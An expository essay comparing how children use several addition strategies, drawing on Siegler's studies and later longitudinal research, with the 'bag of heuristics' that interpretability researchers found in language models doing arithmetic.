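# Children's mixed strategies in arithmetic and the bag of heuristics in language models

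## How children and language models add, and what a true likeness would require

A child learning to add small numbers may count on her fingers for one problem, split the next into easier pieces, and remember the answer to another. Siegler (1988) argued in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that individual children know and use several such methods over the same period, whereas earlier researchers had credited each age with one. Researchers have also found a mixture in the way large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the answers of four models to a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that each push the model towards some answers.

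The comparison matters because some proposals for safer AI, such as the start-up Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), depend on systems that reason the way people do. Models trained on text may or may not reason this way. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that such models may share cognitive processes with human learners, but they studied small networks that they had trained only on arithmetic.

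Children and language models both use a mixture of methods to add, but this is a weak similarity because the methods differ in kind. A child chooses among strategies, which here means whole procedures that can each yield an answer alone. A model combines heuristics, meaning partial rules that favour some answers when the numbers fit a pattern, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180". Knowing how a child chooses a strategy therefore doesn't explain how a model combines its heuristics.

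There is little direct evidence on whether children and language models add in similar ways. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) rebuilds Siegler's theory as a small neural network with some parts borrowed from language models. But Rahman and Shrager gave the network finger-counting and recall as separate strategies from the start, so it can't show what a model trained on text learns to do by itself. Any likeness therefore has to be inferred by comparing studies of children with studies of models.

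### Three plus five, worked every way

Suppose a child has to work out 3 + 5. These are the methods that researchers usually distinguish:

| Strategy | What the child does | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting-all | "1, 2, 3" while raising three fingers; "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" while raising five more; then "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8" over all the raised fingers | 16 |
| Shortcut-sum | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8" in one run | 8 |
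| Counting-on from the first number | Starts at 3: "4, 5, 6, 7, 8" | 5 |
| Min strategy | Starts at 5: "6, 7, 8" | 3 |
| Decomposition | 3 + 3 is 6, and 2 more is 8 | none needed |
| Retrieval | "8" | none |

Adding *a* and *b* takes 2(*a* + *b*) counts with counting-all, *a* + *b* with shortcut-sum, *b* with counting-on from the first number, and the smaller of the two numbers with the min strategy (hence its name).

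A method with fewer counts is not always easier. Counting-all is long, but Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, point out that it combines things a child could do before she learned addition: produce three fingers, produce five fingers, and say how many there are. In shortcut-sum and counting-on, she also has to know when to stop. One common account is that she keeps a second tally, so that "four" is also the first step past three, "five" the second, and so on up to the fifth. The min strategy is counting-on from the larger number, which comes second in 3 + 5. On 5 + 3 an observer could not tell it from counting-on from the first number, so *Is counting hindering learning?* (2020), a study of third and fourth graders in Melbourne, never put the larger number first.

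Decomposition uses facts the child already remembers, here 3 + 3 = 6. It is especially useful for larger sums, where a child can make ten first, turning 8 + 6 into 8 + 2 + 4. Retrieval has no steps to describe, and children who use it tend to say they "just knew it". Siegler calls every method other than retrieval a backup strategy, because a child can fall back on it when no answer comes to mind with enough confidence.

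The strategy names can mislead readers who compare studies, because the same name can refer to different methods. *Materials count* (Schiffman and Laski, 2018) uses "count-all" for the long method with three separate counts. *Is counting hindering learning?* illustrates "count-all" with a single count from one to eight, which is shortcut-sum. Siegler's "counting from one" is broad enough to cover both.

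### The staircase and the waves

In the older view, children replace one of these methods with another as they develop. A developmental-psychology textbook from Macmillan attributes the general view to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children pass through distinct stages with only brief transitions between them. Siegler compared it to a staircase. A child thinks in one way for a long time (the tread), then moves up suddenly to a higher way and stays there. In this view, first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, as in the min model that Groen and Parkman proposed in 1972, and older children retrieve the answer from memory.

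Siegler's alternative is called overlapping waves. In his book *Emerging Minds*, in a passage that Time quotes, he describes development as "a gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking". The two views would look different on a graph with age along the bottom and a curve for each strategy showing how often a child uses it. On the staircase view, one curve stays near 100 per cent and then drops as the next jumps up, whereas on the wave view several curves are above zero at every age. Counting-all might be the tallest at five, while the min strategy is climbing and retrieval already handles a few easy problems. Years later retrieval might dominate, but the child would still sometimes count. Children also add new strategies over time and eventually stop using some old ones.

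The overlapping waves theory requires that a single child use more than one method during the same period. If every child in a class switched abruptly from counting to retrieval, but each in a different month, the class average would still show two smooth, crossing curves. Testing the theory therefore requires a record of which method each child used on each problem. A child who used one method on every problem in March and another on every problem in April would be evidence against the theory.

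According to Rahman and Shrager, the work of Siegler and his coworkers overthrew the stage view. Shrager is not neutral, since he and Siegler published the first model of this kind together in 1984, but the claim is at least testable against data.

### From "36 + 59 =" to an answer

A language model works on tokens, the chunks of text that make up its vocabulary. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, each whole number up to some limit is one token. In Meta's Llama3-8B, the limit is 1,000. The prompt (the text a user gives the model) "36 + 59 =" therefore becomes four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation of the prompt.

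The four vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information from one position to another. The vector for "=" at first holds no information about 36 or 59, so some head has to copy it there. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has a fixed input pattern and a fixed output vector. The better the incoming vector matches the neuron's pattern, the higher the neuron's activation, which is just a number. The MLP's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

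$$\text{output} = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ its output vector. The model adds this output to the running vector at that position and hands the total to the next layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the equals sign into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so token $i$ with logit $z_i$ has probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

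An invented example, much tidier than real neurons, shows how partial rules could combine to give an exact answer. One neuron activates when a sum falls in the nineties and adds 2 to the logits of 90 to 99. Another activates when a sum ends in 5 and adds 2 to the logit of every number ending in 5. Neither neuron alone can answer 36 + 59, but together they add 4 to the logit of 95 and only 2 to those of 94 and 85. If all the logits started equal, 95 would end up 7.4 times as probable as either.

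The model goes through all of these layers once for each token it produces. It can write out its working before the answer, and then use each digit it has written in the steps that follow. This working may spell out a complete strategy, such as adding the units and carrying the one. The heuristics apply when the model instead gives the answer straight after the equals sign.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

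A neuron that activates on certain sums might not affect the answer, so researchers alter the model and observe what changes.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part of the model. A researcher can set the part's activation to zero or, as Nikankin and colleagues do, replace it with its average over many prompts. Using the average preserves the part's usual contribution but removes information about the particular numbers in the prompt. If the logit of the right answer then falls, the part was helping to produce that answer for this sum.

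Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with that part's activation from a different prompt, rather than silencing the part. For example, researchers run the model on "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and store the activations. They then run it on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, but insert the stored activation at one chosen part. If the probability of 158 drops, or that of 38 rises, that part carries information that matters to the answer. Repeating this for each part identifies a circuit, the subset of parts that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and test whether the model still answers correctly.

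Nobody can do this to a child. The nearest equivalent is to limit her time. In *Is counting hindering learning?* the children solved the same 36 problems twice, once by any method they liked and once with three seconds per problem, which makes counting very difficult. But the time limit takes away whole strategies and can't target the parts within them.

### Six questions to put to each case

1. Can each item give an answer alone? A strategy can, by definition: the min strategy gets from 3 + 5 to 8 with no help from decomposition. For a heuristic, the test is whether the right answer still comes out on top when little else in the model is there to support it. There is a complication on the children's side. Hansen and colleagues propose that what others call strategies may often break down into smaller elements that a child assembles while solving the problem. If they are right, a heuristic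 might have a better counterpart in one of those elements than in counting-on as a whole.

2. Does one item run at a time, or do many act together? Choosing means that one candidate does the work and the others stand aside, at least for the moment. Adding means that many contribute to the same answer on the same problem. This question and the one about answering alone bear most heavily on the comparison, because it makes little sense to talk of choosing among things when none of them could do the job.

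3. Does use fit the problem? Schiffman and Laski give the example of a child who might count on for 8 + 3 but decompose 8 + 9. *Is counting hindering learning?* separates two kinds of fit: to the numbers in the problem, and to what works best for this particular child. A heuristic that responds to number patterns has the first kind almost for free. The second is harder to show, since it calls for some trace of how well each method has worked before. Training does leave such a trace in a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix how it responds, but a trace of past error is not yet a choice between methods.

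4. Do proportions shift gradually while old methods persist? For children the record runs over weeks or years, and for models over checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through training. Gradual change is weak evidence in a model, because training adjusts the weights in small steps anyway. It would be more telling if an old mechanism went on producing answers after a better one had appeared.

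5. Does using one method build another? A child who counts out 3 + 5 and arrives at 8 has just had an occasion to connect "3 + 5" with "8", and researchers have long supposed that retrieval grows out of such occasions. A model in ordinary training on text gets the correct next token from the text, whatever its own parts would have produced. For a real parallel, the output of one mechanism would have to be what another learns from.

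6. Can the system report what it did? Researchers ask children "How did you do it?" and compare the reply with moving fingers, murmured numbers and the time taken. They can put the same question to a model and compare its reply with the circuit. An accurate reply and a merely plausible one can read the same, and the risk is larger with a model, because the text it learned from is full of people explaining how to carry the one.

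## Siegler's 1987 study of solution times and children's reports

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists timed young children doing addition to try to find out how they did it. A child who counts takes longer when she has more counts to make, so her times over many problems should show which numbers she is counting. This reasoning led to the min model, which holds that first and second graders consistently count on from the larger number. Siegler's 1987 study, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, reproduced the pattern of times behind the min model, but the children reported using the min strategy on only about a third of trials.

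### How solution times led to the min model

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, described counting as a device with two operations. The child sets a mental counter to a starting number and then raises it one step at a time. If setting the counter takes $\alpha$ seconds and each step takes $\beta$ seconds, a problem that needs $x$ steps takes

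$$T = \alpha + \beta x$$

They compared five ways of solving $m + n$, which differ only in $x$, the number of counts. A child could start from zero and count both numbers, which makes $x = m + n$. She could also start from the first number, the second, the smaller or the larger, and count up by the other one. Starting from the larger is called the min strategy, because $x$ is then the smaller number. Each procedure predicts a different pattern of solution times. For example, a child who starts from zero should take longer on 4 + 1 than on 2 + 1, whereas a child who uses the min strategy makes only one count on each.

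Thirty first graders answered all 21 problems with totals up to 5, on each of three days, by pressing numbered buttons. Suppes and Groen averaged the times for correct answers on the third day and fitted a straight line to these times for each procedure. The min strategy fitted best, with about 0.7 seconds per count and 3.3 seconds for everything else. If the children did add this way, they had probably worked it out for themselves, because most first-grade teachers did not teach a set procedure for such sums.

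Suppes and Groen gave three reasons to be cautious about their result. All but three of the 21 problems contain a 0 or a 1, and children may have special rules for those. A child who looked up answers in a memorised table could produce the same times if the search took the right amount of time. And different children might use different procedures. Groen (1967) followed up this last possibility in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*. He gave 37 first graders the 55 problems with totals up to 9 on five successive days, so that he could fit the five procedures to each child's times separately.

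According to *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013), Groen and Parkman's well-known 1972 study found that the smaller number was again the best predictor of first graders' times, and that each extra count added about 410 milliseconds. But children answered doubles such as 3 + 3 faster, and large doubles seemed to take no longer than small ones. Groen and Parkman suggested that children retrieved these answers from memory, so their account already included a second strategy, but only for doubles.

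Over the next fifteen years the min model became the accepted account of how first and second graders add. According to Siegler, researchers found the same straight line in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and in individual children as well as in groups.

### Siegler sorted the times by strategy

Siegler timed children from kindergarten to second grade as they solved problems and asked them after each one how they had solved it. When he averaged all the times, they rose in a straight line with the smaller number in the problem, as in earlier studies. From those averages alone, he would have drawn the same conclusion as earlier researchers.

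The children's own accounts were quite different. They described five approaches, including the min strategy, counting from one, and retrieval, and most children reported at least three. They said they had used the min strategy on 36% of trials.

Siegler then grouped the times by what the child reported doing on that trial, and calculated how much of the variance in each group the min model explained. Variance measures how much the times differ from one another. A model that explains 100% of it predicts every time exactly, while one that explains none does no better than predicting the overall average for every problem. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance, more than in his data as a whole or in past studies. For every other reported approach, it explained less than 40%. Siegler concluded, "Despite all this support, the min model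 is wrong."

The numbers in a problem also affected which strategy children used. Children used the min strategy most when the smaller number was very small and the other much larger. Kindergarteners and first graders used it considerably more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often counted from one. This is sensible because the min strategy replaces ten counts with one on 9 + 1 but only halves the counting on 5 + 5, and young children find each count harder when they start from a number like 5 than from one.

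Most individual children reported several approaches, as the overlapping waves theory predicts. Testing whether children gradually change how often they use each approach requires following the same children over time.

### How several strategies can average out to one straight line

An invented example shows how averages could have misled so many researchers. Suppose a child solves 9 + 1, 8 + 2, 7 + 3 and 6 + 4 ten times each, and never counts on from the larger number. Sometimes she remembers the answer, which takes 2 seconds. Otherwise she counts from one to ten, which takes 7 seconds. She remembers the answer to 9 + 1 most often and 6 + 4 least often.

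| Problem | Trials on which she remembers (2 s) | Trials on which she counts from one (7 s) | Her average time | Average of a child who always uses the min strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 8 | 2 | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 8 + 2 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| 7 + 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 6 + 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |

The last column shows a second invented child, who needs 2.5 seconds to start and half a second for each count. The two children have identical averages, so a researcher who saw only those would conclude that both count on from the larger number. Their individual trials differ, because the first child always took either 2 or 7 seconds. Neither of her methods gets slower as the smaller number grows, and her average rises only because she uses the slower method more often.

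The children in Siegler's study were less extreme than this, since they used the min strategy on more than a third of trials, but their choices shifted in a similar way. They retrieved answers most often when both numbers were small, and counted from one, the longest method, mainly when both were large. When the smaller number is large, both numbers are, so children counted from one more often on these problems. That would make the average time rise with the smaller number even if nobody used the min strategy.

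Suppes and Groen partly anticipated this problem. They noted that their equation holds only if all children solve a given problem in the same way, and they expected a worse fit otherwise. In Siegler's data, the fit was worse across all trials than on the min trials alone, where it rose to 86%. But the times for all trials still fit a straight line well enough for the min model to be accepted.

Fitting each child separately doesn't remove the problem either, because one child's data can still average over different strategies. Groen averaged each child's correct times for a problem over as many as four days, then fitted a line across all of that child's problems. If a child remembered some answers and counted out others, Groen's method would still have fitted a single line to that child's times.

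### Whether children can say what they did

Siegler's conclusion depends on the children's reports. Groen had considered using reports twenty years earlier but decided against it because timing seemed safer. He thought that thinking aloud might change how a child solved the problem, and that an experimenter might prompt her without meaning to. With children this young, he warned, the results could be "totally misleading". More elaborate questions might draw out clearer answers, but they would also make the child more likely to use a method she wouldn't normally use.

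Sorting the times by report addresses much of this worry. If the children had invented their reports, the sorting would have been effectively random, and the min model would have fitted each group of trials about equally well. The gap between 86% and less than 40% is hard to explain unless the reports carried information about what the children had done. Siegler adds that several other measures supported the same conclusion.

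This is evidence about the reports as a whole, so individual reports could still be wrong. In a later study by Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. The solution times are also better evidence about reports of counting on, where the min model makes a precise prediction, than about reports of retrieval.

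Asking children to report their strategies can change which ones they use, even if the reports are accurate. A child who knows that an adult will ask "How did you do it?" may prefer a method that is easy to describe. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, examined the use of such reports with adults, and Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, cite that work as evidence that asking for reports alters people's strategies.

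Children may not react to questions as adults do, but the concern still applies to Siegler's design. His averaged times offer a partial check, because they matched the pattern that researchers had found by timing children without questioning them. The check is weak because, as his study showed, different mixtures of strategies can have the same average. If the questions had led children to count a little more and retrieve a little less, the averaged times could have fit a straight line just as well.

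The figure of 36% is therefore less certain than the finding that children used several strategies. The questions seem much more likely to have shifted the proportions modestly than to have created all of the variety. If they had created all of it, children who normally used only counting on would have had to take up other methods merely because they were asked, and their solution times would have had to change to match.

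Uittenhove and colleagues collected their adults' reports in a separate session, after the timed sessions, so that the questions would not affect the solution times. But each report then describes a different attempt at the problem from the one they timed, and someone who counted the first time may remember the answer the next time. Siegler needed to know what a child had done on a particular trial, so he had to ask straight away.

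### When "I just knew it" may mean fast counting

Reports of retrieval are the hardest to check, because there are no moving fingers or murmured numbers to compare them with. Some psychologists now doubt such reports even from adults, who seem most likely to remember that 2 + 3 is 5.

The dispute goes back to Groen and Parkman, who found that adults' solution times also rose with the smaller number, but by only 20 milliseconds per unit. They judged this too fast for counting and proposed that adults nearly always retrieve the answer from memory, and count slowly on the roughly 5% of trials where retrieval fails. This would explain the 20 milliseconds if those adults count at a first grader's pace of 410 milliseconds per unit, since 5% of 410 is 20.5. Groen and Parkman therefore explained the adults' times as an average over two strategies, but took the children's much steeper increase as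 evidence of a single strategy.

Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested that adults may instead be counting at that speed. They timed 91 university students on the sixteen addition problems with numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Apart from the doubles, times rose steadily with both numbers, for example from 673 milliseconds for 2 + 1 to 768 for 2 + 4. The sum predicted the times best, with each additional unit adding about 20 milliseconds. They proposed that an adult solving 3 + 2 moves three steps and then two more along a mental number sequence, so quickly that it feels like remembering.

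Defenders of retrieval reply that retrieving answers from memory can also take longer for larger sums. Children meet small sums more often and make more counting errors on large ones, so "2 + 4" may have a weaker link to its answer and more wrong answers competing with it. Zbrodoff (1995) found support for this by having people learn sums with letters, such as A + 3. Unequal practice combined with interference between similar problems was enough to make larger problems slower, without counting.

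Uittenhove and colleagues think practice is too weak an explanation. When people decide whether a string of letters is a word, a fifty-fold difference in how common the word is changes their times by only about 15 milliseconds, whereas solution times for 2 + 1 and 2 + 4 differ by more than 90 milliseconds. The comparison is only suggestive, because recognising a word and recalling a sum are different tasks.

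Their own experiment was a better test. They gave 90 adults all 81 sums with numbers from 1 to 9, and focused on people who said they had retrieved the answer to every very small sum. This should exclude the occasional slow counting that Groen and Parkman had proposed, since adults would presumably notice themselves counting. Times still rose with the size of the numbers, but only when both were 4 or less. On the other sums with totals up to 10, the times were consistent with retrieval.

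The researchers connect this limit with the idea that people can hold about four items in the focus of attention at once. The limit complicates the theory because, as they acknowledge, if adults were simply using a faster version of children's counting, there would be no reason for it to stop at 4.

Doubles such as 3 + 3 cause a further difficulty. Barrouillet and Thevenot accept the usual view that adults retrieve the answers to these from memory, yet in their data 1 + 1 took 590 milliseconds, 3 + 3 took 699 and 4 + 4 took 642. If retrieval times can differ by over 100 milliseconds, a rise in times is not enough to prove that someone counted. Barrouillet and Thevenot rely on a very regular rise across many problems, which is better evidence, but the memory theories can accommodate at least some of it. Researchers still disagree about this.

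In Siegler's study, children may have counted rapidly on some trials where they said they remembered the answer, and the solution times can't rule this out. Counting steps of a few hundredths of a second would be very hard to detect among differences of whole seconds. A child who counted quickly through both numbers would also produce times that increase with the total, not the smaller number, so the min model would fail on those trials just as it would if she had remembered the answer.

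The doubt about retrieval doesn't affect the main result, though, because a child who counts from one on 5 + 5 and counts on from 9 on 9 + 1 is already using two strategies, and neither is retrieval. But if adults are counting very fast, then part of the apparent move from counting to memory as children develop is counting getting faster.

### A good fit to an average does not identify a single method

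Averaging data can also mislead psychologists outside arithmetic. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* (1994) concerns models of how people judge similarity and identify objects. Because averaging changes the structure of the data, these models often fit the averages extremely well even when they don't fit any one person's data. Siegler found a form of this error that is harder to avoid, because testing one person at a time doesn't help if she changes her method from one problem to the next.

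Researchers replicated the straight line for fifteen years, and each replication described the averages correctly, so more data of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Siegler needed a second source of information about each trial so that he could separate the trials by strategy before averaging them. The children's reports were imperfect, but they served this purpose because he could check them against solution times, which the children had no reason to adjust.

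The same caution applies to language models. A model's average accuracy might fall smoothly as the numbers get larger, but this could happen whether the model follows one procedure and sometimes makes mistakes or uses a bag of heuristics. Researchers therefore also need to examine what happens inside the model on particular sums.

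## Following the same children over months and years

Researchers have to follow individual children while their methods are changing to find out whether the change is gradual, because group averages can hide sudden switches. Studies of the same children over time show that they pick up addition methods in a loose order and keep using old methods after finding better ones. Children also differ greatly in how far and how fast they move away from counting.

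### Watching children discover the min strategy

Siegler and Jenkins set out to observe children discovering the min strategy, using what psychologists call a microgenetic study. *The microgenetic method* (1991) lists three features of this approach: researchers observe individual children throughout a change, observe them often enough to see it happen, and analyse every trial to work out what caused it.

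Children usually learn the min strategy at five or six, so Siegler and Jenkins tested a group of four- and five-year-olds and selected those who showed no sign of knowing it. According to Siegler's 1988 description, written while the study was under way, they gave each child seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. After every problem they asked the child how she had solved it and checked her explanation against a videotape. This let them identify the exact trial on which she first used the min strategy.

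Accounts of the study differ on how many children took part. Siegler wrote in 1988 that seven of nine children discovered the min strategy. Jones and VanLehn's *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (1991) gives the figure as seven of eight, over 11 weeks, citing Siegler and Jenkins's 1989 book, *How Children Discover New Strategies*. The later figure is more likely to be final, since Siegler's 1988 report came out before the study had ended.

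Some of the seven children first used the min strategy within five sessions, and others only between the 25th and the 30th. As far as Siegler and Jenkins could tell, the only relevant teaching the children received in those weeks was their school's usual instruction in counting-all, so they probably worked out the min strategy themselves.

According to Jones and VanLehn, all eight children also invented shortcut-sum, which generally came before the min strategy and may have helped them reach it. Some children then began shortcut-sum with the larger number, so on 2 + 5 they counted from one to five and continued with "6, 7". To get from there to the min strategy, a child only has to skip the count from one to five.

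Siegler and Jenkins looked for signs that children seek a new method when their old one fails, and found none. The children first used the min strategy on ordinary problems such as 4 + 1 and 5 + 2, and some had already solved the same problem in another way. They took longer than usual on the problem where they made the discovery and on those just before it, but their error rates suggest that these problems weren't particularly hard. Siegler and Jenkins proposed that failure may drive the changes that give children better answers, but that changes that mainly save effort may come about in other ways.

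Children who had discovered the min strategy didn't immediately use it for everything. At one point the group used it on only 15% of the trials on which they counted. Siegler and Jenkins then introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which takes 27 counts when starting from one but only three with the min strategy. Within two sessions, the children were using the min strategy on 65% of counting trials, and they kept this up when they returned to ordinary problems such as 7 + 4. These percentages are averages over a small group, so they don't show how sharply any one child changed.

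The two accounts also differ on the effect of the large numbers. In 1988, Siegler thought that they helped children discover the min strategy and use it more. Jones and VanLehn, citing the book, report that the large numbers increased its use only among children who had already discovered it. The later account fits the record of first uses better. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, report that 71% of first uses were on problems with two small numbers, which would be five of the seven children. Only one child seems to have discovered the strategy on a problem with a number above ten.

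Grupe and Bray's own results are more consistent with large numbers helping children start to use the min strategy. They gave 27 kindergartners, aged about six, 12 problems per session, twice a week for 12 weeks. Nearly 90% of the time, children first used retrieval, shortcut-sum and counting aloud from one on problems with two small numbers. But they first used the min strategy equally often on small problems, problems with one number between 6 and 9, and problems with one number above ten. Each session had six small problems and only three of each larger kind, so children were twice as likely to first use the min strategy on any given larger problem as on any given small one.

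The studies are hard to compare, though, because Grupe and Bray counted a child's first use of a strategy as a discovery. Some of their six-year-olds may already have used the min strategy at home or in class, and the large problems may have given them a reason to use it again. Siegler and Jenkins had selected children who showed no sign of knowing it. In both studies, children didn't need to fail before they started using a strategy. Grupe and Bray found that children answered at least 78% of the trials correctly when they first used a strategy.

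Other research found the same pattern. In Science News' *Learning in Waves*, Siegler summarised about 50 microgenetic studies from the previous decade. He said that learning was usually gradual, and that children often went back to older ways of thinking for a while after discovering better ones. They made discoveries while succeeding at a task as well as while failing.

### Three years of counting on fingers

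Siegler and Jenkins studied a handful of children for a few months. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 Swiss children from the age of about four and a half to seven and a half. They filmed the children doing addition twice a year, seven times in all. Because they classified strategies by what the children did with their fingers, they didn't have to rely on the children's explanations. A second observer checked a sample of the recordings and agreed with the first about the strategy 95% of the time.

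Krenger and colleagues call counting-all on the fingers "modeling" and shortcut-sum on the fingers "concrete counting-on." Despite its name, concrete counting-on starts from one. In ordinary counting-on, the child raises fingers only for the number she is adding. They chose the name because they think shortcut-sum may be a transitional step between counting-all and counting-on. The child already counts continuously, as in counting-on, but still represents both numbers on her fingers, as in counting-all.

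The children started with ten problems using numbers up to 5. Those who got at least eight right went on to eight harder ones, such as 4 + 9. The table shows the percentage of problems on which children used each method. It covers only children who used their fingers at least once in that session.

| Age | Counting-all | Shortcut-sum | Counting-on | Unclear finger use | No fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
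| 4½ | 21 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 51 |
| 5 | 28 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 46 |
| 5½ | 29 | 13 | 2 | 8 | 49 |
| 6 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 54 |
| 6½ | 20 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 62 |
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 72 |
| 7½ | 4 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 80 |

These figures look much like overlapping waves. Shortcut-sum peaks at age five and counting-all at five and a half, and both then decline slowly while counting-on rises. Children used counting-on mostly on the harder set of problems, and more of them reached that set each year, which could explain part of the rise. But Krenger and colleagues found that counting-on also became more common within the harder set.

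A child who didn't use her fingers may have remembered the answer, split the problem into easier ones, counted silently or guessed, so the last column is not a measure of retrieval. At four and a half, answers given without fingers were right only 38% of the time, so many were probably guesses. By seven and a half, 96% were right.

Krenger and colleagues also individually tracked 142 children who attended every session and used their fingers at some point. Over the three years, 57 of them (40%) used all three finger methods and 54 (38%) used two. The other 31 (22%) used only one, or only gestures that the researchers couldn't classify.

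The expected sequence was counting-all, then shortcut-sum, then counting-on, although a child could skip a step and still fit it. Of the 111 children who used at least two of these methods, 85 fitted the sequence and 26 did not. Krenger and colleagues included 40 of the 85 because two methods first appeared in the same session and nothing else was out of order. Sessions were six months apart, so nobody can tell which method those 40 children found first.

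The children's individual pathways give strong evidence that counting-on comes late, but only weak evidence that counting-all comes before shortcut-sum. In total, shortcut-sum appeared before counting-on in 50 children and after it in only two, and counting-all also usually came before counting-on. Among the children who used both counting-all and shortcut-sum, 27 used counting-all first and 22 used shortcut-sum first, while most of the rest first showed both in the same session.

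Shortcut-sum looks like a passing phase. No child used it as her only finger method throughout the study. Of the 70 children who stopped using their fingers during the study, only 14 used shortcut-sum in their last session with fingers, while 31 used counting-on and 28 used counting-all (a few used more than one). Many children thus seem to have gone straight from counting-all to working without fingers, although they could have used counting-on briefly between two sessions. An earlier study from the same group found that children often make this direct jump on doubles such as 3 + 3.

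Shortcut-sum was the least accurate of the three methods. At six, children got 55% of answers right with it, compared with 67% for counting-all and 89% for counting-on. Krenger and colleagues think it strains memory more than counting-all does, because a child who has raised all her fingers for counting-all only has to count what she sees, while in shortcut-sum she also has to keep a second tally to know when to stop. Weaker children used shortcut-sum more often, which would also lower its accuracy, but the researchers report poor results with it among stronger children too.

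Children who used shortcut-sum early nevertheless did well later. Those who used it as their only finger method at five and a half averaged 41.9 points out of 46 at the end of the study, compared with 36.1 for those who used only counting-all and 33.3 for those who didn't use their fingers. This could mean that shortcut-sum reflects a better understanding of addition even though it causes mistakes. But the shortcut-sum group had only eight children, so the difference may not appear in a larger sample.

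The sequence doesn't show that one method grows out of another. Swiss schools teach counting procedures in first grade and counting on with number lines from second grade, and parents may teach counting on earlier. Some children may have started counting on because an adult showed them how. An experiment could test whether one method leads to the next by teaching children the first and checking whether the second appears sooner. Arthur Baroody, the psychologist who proposed shortcut-sum as a step between the other methods, tried something similar in 1987 by training 17 children in counting-all, but his results were inconclusive.

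### An ordered sequence can still overlap

The staircase view and overlapping waves can both allow for children learning methods in a fixed order. They disagree mainly about whether each new method replaces the one before. A child could learn counting-all at four, shortcut-sum at five and counting-on at six, and still use all three at six and a half. Finding an order therefore doesn't decide between the two views, and it matters more whether the child keeps using her old methods.

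In the Swiss study, 43 of the 112 six-year-olds who used their fingers used two or three of the finger methods in a single session. The proportion was lower at four and a half (6 of 33) and at seven and a half (12 of 81). Most children who used their fingers therefore used only one finger method in a session, which on its own would look quite like a developmental stage.

But those children also solved many problems without their fingers, and their choices depended on the problem. Among children who did well enough to see both sets, those who used their fingers didn't use them on 74% of the easier problems, compared with 46% of the harder ones. They used counting-on for 2% of the easier problems and 12% of the harder ones. Krenger and colleagues also saw many children move back and forth between methods from one session to the next, so those children hadn't completely replaced one way of adding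 with another.

Development is therefore "gradual, not staged" in the sense that old methods persist, but the phrase may wrongly suggest that children pick up methods in any order or that change is always slow. Counting-on nearly always came after shortcut-sum, and Siegler and Jenkins saw use of the min strategy more than quadruple within two sessions, once the problems made it worthwhile. Even then, the children used another counting method in about a third of the trials where they counted.

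### Older children have more ways to add large numbers

Children tend to use fewer methods for single-digit sums as they get older, because remembering the answer is faster than almost any other method. But they can come to use more methods for sums with larger numbers. In *Age-Related Changes in Children’s Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun gave 96 two-digit sums to 33 third graders and 33 fifth graders in France, and asked after each sum how the child had solved it.

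Children in both grades used the same nine strategies that earlier researchers had found in adults, nearly all of them forms of decomposition. For 12 + 46, a child might add the units first (2 + 6, then 10 + 40) or the tens first (10 + 40, then 2 + 6). She might also round 12 up to 20, add 46 and take away 8, or move the 6 from 46 to 12 to make 18 + 40. Occasionally a child remembered the answer.

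Each child used only some of the nine strategies, with third graders averaging 1.9 and fifth graders 3.1. Eleven third graders and two fifth graders solved all 96 problems in the same way. Third graders added the units first on 83% of problems, probably because French schools had taught them this method in the previous two years. Fifth graders did so on only 46%, and more often added the tens first or remembered the answer.

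The amount of variety in this depends on how finely one divides the strategies. Adding the units first and adding the tens first use the same two smaller sums in a different order. If they count as one strategy, it accounts for about 91% of the third graders' solutions and 77% of the fifth graders'. The older children still vary more, but the gap is considerably smaller than that between 83% and 46%.

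Lemaire and Brun also timed the children on single-digit sums. Differences in speed on these sums accounted for 44% of the relationship between age and the number of strategies. This may be because a child who can quickly work out 2 + 6 has more attention left for deciding how to split up 12 + 46. Age still made a difference after Lemaire and Brun allowed for speed, perhaps because older children have had longer to discover other strategies.

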